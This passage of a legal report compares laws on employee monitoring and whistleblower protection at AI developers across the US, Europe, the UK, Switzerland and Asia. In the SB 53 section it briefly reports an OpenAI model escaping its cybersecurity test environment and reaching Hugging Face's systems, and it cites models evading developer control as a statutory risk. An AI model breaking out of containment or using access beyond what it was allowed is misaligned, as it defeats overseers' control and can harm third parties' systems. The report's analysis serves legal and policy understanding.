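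She also has to show that she acted with others or on their behalf, or was trying to get them to act. Her Slack discussion helps because her call to the reporter could count as a continuation of it. A colleague who called the newspaper alone, without having spoken up at work, would have a weaker federal claim. In California, a separate statute forbids punishing even a lone employee for disclosing working conditions, though it does not allow employees to disclose trade secrets.

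How she described the product could matter too. In a 1953 case known as *Jefferson Standard*, television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld the technicians' dismissal for disloyalty. If the researcher told the reporter only that the model was dangerous, the company would cite this case. The case would help the company less if she had explained that the testers asked for more time and didn't get it.

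She told the reporter about both, and the company will say it fired her for the test result. On 23 September 2026, in *Lion Elastomers*, the Board restored a standard that helps employers in cases like this. An employer may discipline misconduct during protected activity if it can show that it would have imposed the same discipline without that activity, according to The National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026). The company would have to show that it fires people who give confidential test results to reporters, whatever else they complain about. That would be hard to prove if it had overlooked an executive's leak to the same newspaper in the spring.

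## Legal limits in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia

A signed monitoring policy defeats most privacy claims in the United States, but it counts for much less in Europe. European workers keep a right to privacy on their employer's systems even if the employer has banned personal use. If they challenge the monitoring, a court has to consider whether it was proportionate, meaning that it served a legitimate aim and went no further than that aim needed.

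Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The European Union's 27 members also apply its data-protection regulation and AI Act, and several have added their own employment rules.

### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its computers. In early July 2007 it circulated a notice saying that it had dismissed an employee partly for such use and that it had a duty to monitor employees' work. From 5 to 13 July it recorded Bărbulescu's messages in real time. On the afternoon of 13 July it asked him why he used the internet more than his colleagues, and he replied that he had used the account only for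 work. Fifty minutes after asking, the company presented him with a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

Bărbulescu then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. He brought it against Romania rather than his employer because the Convention binds governments, and it requires them to protect people against private employers too. A panel of seven judges ruled against him, but the Grand Chamber ruled in his favour by eleven votes to six, according to the court's *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court accepted that employers may check whether staff are doing their jobs, but held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace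 to zero".

National courts now have to consider six factors:

1. Notice. The employer should normally tell staff in advance that it may monitor their messages, and what the monitoring involves. Bărbulescu's employer had not told him that it might read what he wrote.
2. Extent. Reading messages is more intrusive than recording when someone sent them and to whom. It also matters whether the employer monitored all messages or only some, for how long, and how many people saw the results.
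3. Reasons. Reading messages needs a stronger justification than logging traffic. One Romanian court had mentioned the risk of leaked trade secrets, but the Strasbourg judges called this theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had leaked any.
4. Alternatives. A court should ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim without reading everything.
5. Consequences. These include any punishment, and whether the employer used the results only for the purpose it had declared. Bărbulescu had lost his job.
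6. Safeguards. In particular, the employer should not be able to read messages unless it has warned the employee that it might.

The employee must also be able to go to a court that can examine these points.

The company's best argument was that it had to read Bărbulescu's messages to check his claim that they were about work. The Romanian courts accepted this without finding out whether the company had already read the messages when it asked him about them. It may well have done so, since it had been recording his messages for more than a week and produced the transcript within an hour.

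The Court awarded Bărbulescu no damages. It left governments wide discretion over how to protect staff, so the six factors are a minimum, and national law determines whether a worker dismissed as he was gets the job back.

### When an employer may monitor secretly

A company that suspects theft cannot give staff advance notice of monitoring without also warning the thief. *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, allows some secret monitoring for this reason. A supermarket near Barcelona had recorded unexplained losses of about €82,000 between February and June 2009. The manager installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the checkouts, and told staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days the hidden cameras had recorded cashiers and other staff stealing goods or letting people leave without paying. The supermarket dismissed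 14 employees, and five of them took the case to Strasbourg.

The employees lost before the Grand Chamber, although a smaller panel had found in their favour. The judges applied the *Bărbulescu* factors and held that the lack of notice did not decide the case by itself. The employer's losses were large, several people seemed to be working together, and a warning might have defeated the purpose of the recording. The cameras covered only the checkout area, and three people had watched the recordings before the employees learned of them.

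Under the judgment, only an overriding public or private interest can justify monitoring workers without notice, and a slight suspicion of wrongdoing is not enough. The judges also ranked places by how much privacy a worker can expect. The expectation is near the bottom of the scale at a supermarket till, where customers can watch, but "remains high in closed working areas such as offices".

An AI developer with evidence that several engineers had copied model weights would have a strong case for secretly recording file transfers for two weeks. The case for secretly reading everyone's messages after a single embarrassing article would be much weaker, because messages reveal more than footage of a till and the developer would have no particular suspects.

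### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly all handling of information about identifiable people. It covers email archives and logs that show who opened a file. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU, so guidance from its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), helps explain both.

An employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, and consent seldom qualifies. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* explains that consent must be free, and that workers are likely to feel they have no choice. US courts have generally accepted a worker's signature as consent.

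Most private employers rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for monitoring. They have to identify a real interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and check that the workers' interests don't outweigh it. Protecting model weights would easily count as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, especially if the company could have reduced the need for monitoring by limiting access to the weights.

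Messages also contain what the law calls special category data, such as information about health, political opinions and union membership. The ICO gives the example of a bank that wants to monitor all its email to prevent fraud and protect commercially sensitive information. This monitoring could pick up emails to union representatives or occupational health staff, so the bank needs an additional legal ground for it. An AI developer that scans all its staff's Slack messages needs one for the same reason.

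An employer must complete a data protection impact assessment before any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. This is a written analysis of what it plans to collect and why, the risks to staff, and how it will reduce them. The employer must also tell staff what it collects and why, delete the data once it no longer needs them, and normally give employees a copy of their own data on request. Fines under the EU regulation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

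Member states may add more specific rules for employment. German law allows employers to process staff data to investigate a crime only if they have documented facts that point to a suspect. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that such national rules must add protection for workers instead of merely repeating the GDPR, which put parts of the German law in doubt. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but governments disagreed about the text and postponed a vote planned for 29 June, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

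### Screenshots in France and keystrokes in Germany

In December 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring its staff too closely. Software on their computers took regular screenshots and counted a person as inactive after a few minutes without typing or moving the mouse. The company could deduct pay for inactive time that an employee did not make up. Cameras also filmed staff continuously and recorded sound. The CNIL found that the software could not measure working time reliably, since people also work on the phone and in meetings. The company had not done an impact assessment and had told staff about the software only orally.

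In July 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to consider keystroke recordings that a company had used to justify dismissing a web developer. The company had told staff that it would log their internet traffic and use of its systems, and then installed a keylogger on his computer that recorded everything he typed and took screenshots. The recordings suggested that he had worked on private projects during office hours. The court excluded them because the company had installed the software without any concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct. He had admitted some private use, but the court held that this did not justify dismissal without a prior warning.

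In 2023, however, the same court held that judges can generally use footage from openly installed cameras to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the employer violated data-protection law. The employee may therefore lose the job, though the employer may still have to pay a fine or damages.

Meta was probably right, legally, to leave its European staff out of its keystroke and screenshot programme. Including them would have been very difficult to defend under either decision, because they were not suspected of anything and the company could have used paid volunteers instead.

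### The German works council's veto

German employees can also block monitoring before it starts, through a works council. Staff in any workplace with at least five permanent employees may elect one, and it represents them whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council must agree before the employer introduces technology designed to monitor staff's behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this requirement to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The requirement therefore covers most software that records what named people do, including email, chat and door badge systems.

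If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council therefore has no absolute veto, but the employer has to negotiate with it. A council can get a court order against software that the employer has introduced without it.

The resulting agreement usually sets out what the company records, who may look at it, when the company deletes it, and whether managers may use it to discipline anyone. It protects against function creep better than most other safeguards. Meta could have dropped its promise not to use its recordings to assess performance, but a German employer that had made the same promise in a works agreement would need the council's consent or a new decision by the board to do so. The agreement can't lower the protection the GDPR gives, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024.

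A works council's right to approve workplace technology depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser, because the company had no access to what they typed. An AI developer whose staff use its own assistant, on company accounts that store every prompt, would probably need the council's agreement. Some offices have no council, and councils do not represent senior executives.

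### The AI Act

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out that the ban does not apply to software that infers emotions from written text.

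According to the law firm Freshfields, typing patterns count as biometric data, and the ban also covers inferring intentions. It therefore prohibits an insider-risk program from analysing the rhythm of an engineer's typing to infer whether she is angry or planning to steal something, but not from searching her messages for resentment. California's new law on inferring emotions may go further than Europe's on this point.

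A developer might argue that it needs such software for safety. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the safety exception as covering the protection of life and health, but not the protection of property against theft. Model weights are property, but a stolen model could also endanger lives. No court has decided how the exception applies to model weights.

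Other AI systems for monitoring staff are legal but "high-risk". This category includes tools that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or inform decisions about dismissal. It may also cover tools used on contractors, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Act exempts some tools that pose little risk, but not those that profile people, for instance by scoring their reliability or behaviour (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A program that ranks employees by how likely they are to have leaked something would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

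Companies that build high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the system works, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before they start using a system. An AI developer that builds its own leak-search tool for use in the EU would have both sets of duties.

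These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems because the technical standards were late. It did not postpone the existing ban on inferring emotions. Systems already in use on the new date have to comply only once their design changes significantly. That exemption may not help an AI developer much, because it is likely to replace the model inside its tool every few months.

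### The search for a press source

Suppose the company from the US example had its 3,000 staff in an EU country and used a language model to search six months of their messages for whoever leaked the safety test. The search was lawful in the United States but would probably be unlawful in this form in Europe, although no European court appears to have ruled on such a search.

The company has much better reasons for monitoring than Bărbulescu's employer had, because a leak has happened. Whether it gave proper notice depends on the wording of its policy. "We may monitor our systems" would be weak notice that software will read every private Slack conversation, and "We may search the content of messages to investigate a suspected leak" would be far better.

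The extent of the search is the company's biggest problem. The company could begin with the access log, which contains no messages. If the log showed that only 35 people had opened the test report, the company could then search those people's messages from the two weeks before the article for a few distinctive phrases from the report. That would cover 490 person-days of messages instead of about 540,000. This narrower search would miss someone who had heard about the test at lunch, but the company could widen it later if it found good reason. Because the company skipped the access log, it would struggle to persuade a court that it had no less intrusive alternative.

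A careful company would also write down its reasoning before the search, exclude messages to lawyers, doctors and staff representatives, and let only two or three investigators see the results. It should delete anything unrelated to the leak. If an investigator learns that someone is applying for other jobs, the company can't tell that person's manager.

Using software to rank suspects creates a separate problem, because the GDPR generally forbids decisions that seriously affect people if software alone makes them. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. That case concerned banks using another company's score, but an employee whom the software ranked first could make a similar argument. Having a manager merely sign off on the ranking would not protect the company.

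The EU's whistleblower directive prohibits a company from punishing a person whose disclosure meets the directive's conditions, even if the company identified her through a lawful search.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's main guidance on monitoring, published by the ICO in October 2023, requires employers to have a clear purpose and use the least intrusive means of achieving it (ICO, 2023). In one example, an employer discovers that a few remote workers started later than they had recorded, and gives senior managers access to automatic webcam images of staff. The ICO considers this probably unlawful, because the employer could check login times and ask the workers to explain any differences.

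The guidance lists keystroke monitoring as an example of high-risk processing, so it requires an impact assessment. Employers should seek the views of workers or their representatives before introducing monitoring, or record why they did not. They should not monitor "just in case", and writing excessive monitoring into a policy does not make it lawful. An employer that tolerates a few personal calls cannot rely on a formal ban to justify monitoring them.

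Employers may monitor workers secretly only if senior management approves and there are grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, and the monitoring must be as short as possible. In most cases it should not capture communications that workers reasonably expect to be private, such as personal emails. Investigators must ignore and destroy unrelated information unless no employer could reasonably be expected to ignore it. Investigators looking for a leaker, for example, would have to delete evidence of an office affair but could probably keep evidence that someone was copying model weights.

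The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 separately governs interception. Under the Act, a message can still count as being in transmission while it is stored in the system, so a company that opens an email from last month may be intercepting it. US courts generally take the opposite view. UK regulations from 2018 allow businesses to intercept messages on their own systems for listed purposes, such as detecting crime, investigating unauthorised use of the system and checking compliance with rules. The messages must be relevant to the business, and the company must make all reasonable efforts to tell the system's users that it may intercept messages. A leak search would fit best under unauthorised use, if the company's rules clearly forbid using the system to pass on secrets.

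The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed parts of UK data-protection law. According to Brightmine's *Data protection*, employers have had more freedom since 5 February 2026 to let software make important decisions about people, provided they have safeguards. The employee must be able to learn about the decision, contest it and have a person review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on special category data. The ICO began consulting on detailed guidance in March 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

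The Act also created a legal basis for detecting and preventing crime that does not require an employer to weigh its interests against the worker's. This should help a company looking for a spy, since the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to pass trade secrets to a foreign power. It is much less useful for finding a reporter's source, because leaking a company's secrets to a newspaper is usually a breach of contract or confidence rather than a crime.

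It is unclear how strictly the regulator will enforce the new rules. An Information Commission is due to replace the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its intended chair resigned as commissioner in June 2026 after concerns about his conduct at work, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### San Francisco, London and Zurich

Some AI developers have offices in all three cities and use one Slack workspace for all their staff. Neither London nor Zurich is in the EU, so the AI Act and the GDPR do not usually govern how a company monitors its staff there. The European Convention on Human Rights applies in both cities, and the UK and Switzerland each have their own data-protection law.

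Swiss law is in some ways the strictest of the three. An ordinance under the Labour Act forbids systems meant to monitor employees' behaviour at work. Companies may use monitoring technology for other reasons, such as security, if they design the system so that it does not harm employees' health or freedom of movement. The Code of Obligations lets employers process employee data only if the data concern an employee's suitability for the job or are necessary for the employment contract. In 2013 the Federal Supreme Court rejected evidence from spyware that had secretly taken screenshots of a public employee's computer for about three months.

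The practical differences are considerable:

| | San Francisco | London | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed monitoring policy | Gives consent and defeats most privacy claims | Gives notice, but seldom valid consent | Gives notice, but can't override the limits on staff data |
| Search of all stored messages for a press source | Generally lawful | Probably disproportionate without narrower steps first | Probably disproportionate without narrower steps first |
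| Continuous recording of keystrokes | Mostly lawful with notice | Needs an impact assessment and a strong reason | Unlawful if the aim is to monitor behaviour |
| Dismissal based only on software | Lawful until 1 July 2027 | Possible, with safeguards | The employee must learn of it and can ask for human review |

In San Francisco, the company should be most careful with recorded conversations, messages from outsiders and searches that target complaints about working conditions. In London, it should write the impact assessment, consult staff and tell them specifically that it may search the content of messages. In Zurich, it should set up its logs so that analysts first see patterns without names and identify a person only when they have a concrete suspicion.

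The shared workspace makes this harder because a security analyst in San Francisco who searches it for a leaker searches all three offices at once. If the London staff work for a British subsidiary, giving the US parent access to their messages also counts as sending personal data abroad, which requires a separate legal mechanism. The company would have to separate the offices' messages or use the European procedure everywhere. Using it everywhere would be simpler and would probably delay an investigation by only a few days.

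Who is fined for a violation depends on the country. In Britain, the company can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. Swiss criminal fines go up to only 250,000 francs, but they mainly apply to the individual responsible, who could be the head of security.

### China

The text of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR. The law requires a clear purpose, minimal data collection, notice and, for sensitive data or automated decisions, an impact assessment. But it lets employers process staff data without consent when this is necessary to manage personnel under properly adopted workplace rules. It also gives workers little protection against the state, which has a strong interest in AI companies' secrets.

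China's revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, requires staff whose posts give them access to state secrets to get approval before travelling abroad. Limits on their travel and employment continue for a period after they leave those posts. The law does not make an ordinary company's training methods state secrets, so these rules probably do not apply to most engineers at private AI developers unless their employer does classified work.

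Informal limits appear to go further. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain them and use them as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, could not travel abroad freely, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affect. Chinese law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, but employees may hand theirs over when asked in order to keep a good job.

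Travel limits are meant to stop researchers from taking knowledge abroad. They don't stop anyone from sending files over the internet, and they keep researchers away from foreign conferences where they might learn as much as they reveal. No developer in the US or Europe is known to hold its employees' passports. The closest requirement in the draft SL5 standard is that people in sensitive posts give notice of their travel.

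### South Korea and India

In 2009, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled on a search much like the one for a press source. A company had heard that an employee was diverting its profits, and a manager removed the hard disk from the employee's password-protected computer and searched his messages and emails for particular words. Reading them without permission would normally have been a crime, but the judges found it justified because the suspicion was specific, the search terms limited what the manager saw, and the employee had signed an agreement about the use of the computer. This reasoning is close to the Strasbourg court's, and it would give little support to a search of 3,000 people with no particular suspect. Korean employers with at least 30 staff must also discuss surveillance equipment with a joint council of workers and managers, though they don't need its agreement.

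India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives employers unusual freedom to process personal data without consent. They may do so for employment purposes or to protect themselves from loss or liability, and the Act lists preventing corporate espionage and keeping trade secrets confidential as examples. Under rules that the government issued in November 2025, these provisions take effect in May 2027. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require an employer relying on this ground to weigh its interests against the employee's, so an AI developer could probably search its staff's messages for a leaker more freely in Bangalore than in Europe.

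## Legal protection for staff who report safety concerns

An employer that lawfully searches its staff's messages and finds the source of a leak may still have no right to punish that person. It depends on whether the leak was a protected disclosure, which whistleblower laws generally define by four elements:

1. Who speaks. Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors, former staff and job applicants.
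2. What about. Most US laws cover violations of law, and a few also cover dangers.
3. To whom. A regulator nearly always counts and a manager usually does, but a journalist seldom does.
4. With what belief. The speaker normally needs reasonable grounds for the report, and keeps the protection if it turns out to be mistaken.

A report must meet all four conditions to be protected, so an engineer with excellent evidence of a crime can still lose protection by sending it to the wrong person.

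### Dangerous but legal

The second element causes the most trouble at AI developers. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model gives real help to someone attacking a power grid, and her managers release it anyway. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports to government agencies and managers, but only if the employee reasonably believes that the report reveals a violation of a statute or regulation, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*. No US statute specifically forbids releasing such a model, so the researcher's lawyer would have to look for another law that the release might violate.

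*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only by government employees. Federal protections for private-sector staff apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

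Companies can reasonably object to protecting reports of danger, because people disagree much more about what is dangerous than about what is illegal. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that staff would feel free to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A law can meet most of this objection by limiting who may receive the reports. An official who receives a mistaken warning in confidence can close the file without making any trade secrets public.

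### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May, and Kokotajlo kept the equity.

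In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, and to promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

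In July, news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements with staff. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists the clauses they objected to. Some agreements allegedly required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards Congress created for people who report securities violations. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

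The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. The SEC has also penalised companies merely for having such clauses in their contracts, and it applies the rule to private companies, as OpenAI was at the time.

The rule helps the researcher only if her concern involves investors. If the company told them that testing had found no serious risk from cyberattacks, she may be able to report that statement as misleading. If it told them nothing, or told them the truth, she probably can't use the rule. AI developers that go public have to make many more statements to investors, which should give their staff more to report under this rule.

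### Reporting a trade secret

Test results are often trade secrets, so researchers who report them may fear being sued. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a sealed court filing. If an employer's confidentiality agreements don't mention the immunity, it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify.

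The immunity applies to reports of a "violation of law", so it does not clearly cover an employee's confidential memo about a danger that breaks no law, even if she sends it to the right official. The immunity protects her only from liability for disclosing the secret and does not stop the company from dismissing her.

Copying many documents is risky. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the employer's lawsuit at the outset because the employee had not yet shown that he took them only to report a violation. A researcher can explain her purpose much more easily if she copies one test report rather than the whole folder.

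### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, includes protections specifically for AI staff. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report.

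The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
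- evade the control of its developer or user

The researcher's finding about the power grid probably does not qualify. A long blackout could kill more than 50 people, but the model would be helping a human attacker, and the attack would not involve any of the listed weapons. If the model could carry out the attack by itself, she could report the danger.

An employee may have a stronger claim under the act's other ground, which covers violations of its safety rules. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer promised in its framework to run a set of cyberattack tests before every release and skipped half of them, the employee can report a violation of law. The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer's own promises can therefore make some dangerous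 conduct illegal, although the developer can reduce this exposure by promising less.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include loss of control that injures someone and harmful theft of model weights, so the definition may extend to security engineers. It excludes contractors and most other staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and Transformer notes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. At a developer where 100 of 2,000 staff work on safety, the other 1,900 would mostly have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects them if they report a violation of SB 53 but not if they report only a danger.

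A covered employee's protection also depends on who receives the report. The act lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office collects reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who used the office's public form to report a danger that broke no law might have no protection.

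Developers above the revenue threshold must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the act for this channel and for making companies inform staff of their rights.

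If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

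The burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. SB 53's rules on evidence would suit such a dispute, but they apply only to reports the act covers, and concerns about a product's effect on children would seldom involve a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

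### New York and Congress

An ordinary labour law gives researchers in New York broader protection. Since January 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has covered reports of any employer activity that a worker reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and independent contractors. It does not require 50 casualties or any particular kind of weapon, so the power-grid finding would probably qualify. But before going to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, which identifies her before any regulator hears from her. There are exceptions, such as when the danger to the public is imminent and serious.

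New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year*. Its main benefit for staff may be indirect, because a company that hides an incident will be breaking the law, and section 740 already protects people who report such violations. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal.

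The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close much of the gap, but it has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, so an engineer who told a regulator that model weights were badly guarded would be protected.

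Protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people at the company with authority to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could go to federal court and ask for a jury. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay and damages. Companies could not make staff waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first. SB 53 has no such ban on arbitration. Meta used arbitration to enforce a clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company.

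In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had approved new limits on chip exports for the defence bill but had not released its final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It was uncertain whether that text would include the whistleblower amendment. If it doesn't, and the original bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

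### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers a wider group than SB 53, including job applicants, suppliers and shareholders as well as staff and contractors. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, according to Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, but staff may go straight to an authority. If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, it must prove that the dismissal was unrelated to the report.

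The directive protects reports of breaches of the law, including likely future ones, but not reports of dangers that involve no breach. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for these models lists cyberattacks among those risks. A developer that released the power-grid model without doing anything about the danger might therefore be breaking the law in Europe, though it would break no specific law in the United States. The gap in protection remains for systems that the act calls high-risk, because the EU has postponed most duties for them until December 2027.

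Concerns about general-purpose models should go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets officials ask the sender follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. The tool opened about eight months before the directive explicitly protected reports of AI Act breaches. An engineer in San Francisco can also use it, but EU rules against retaliation probably would not apply if an American employer dismissed her there.

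The directive also requires whoever runs a reporting channel to keep the reporter's identity confidential. Only staff authorised to handle reports may know it, unless the reporter agrees or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. The duty covers any detail from which someone could work out the name, such as "one of the two people who ran the March test". Member states must punish anyone who breaks this duty or hinders reports.

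Staff who report a breach are not liable for how they got the information unless getting it was itself a crime. A researcher would not be liable for opening a test report that her job allows her to see, but she would be liable for breaking into a colleague's account.

### The United Kingdom

Since 1999, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 has protected workers in Britain who report that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone is breaking the law. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is true and that making it is in the public interest. Tribunals have interpreted "likely" as more probable than not, which is a problem for AI safety, where a researcher may be worried about a 2% chance of a disaster.

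Under UK law, staff qualify for protection most easily when they report to their employer or a lawyer. To be protected, a report to a regulator on the government's list must concern something within that regulator's remit, and the UK has no general AI regulator. A researcher might have to choose between the data-protection regulator and the energy regulator, neither of which is set up to examine a language model. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

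### What companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its agreements. Transformer criticises the policy for giving little detail on how it protects people who use it, and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A legal team can investigate fairly, but an employee who expects a dispute may not want to give her evidence to the company's lawyers.

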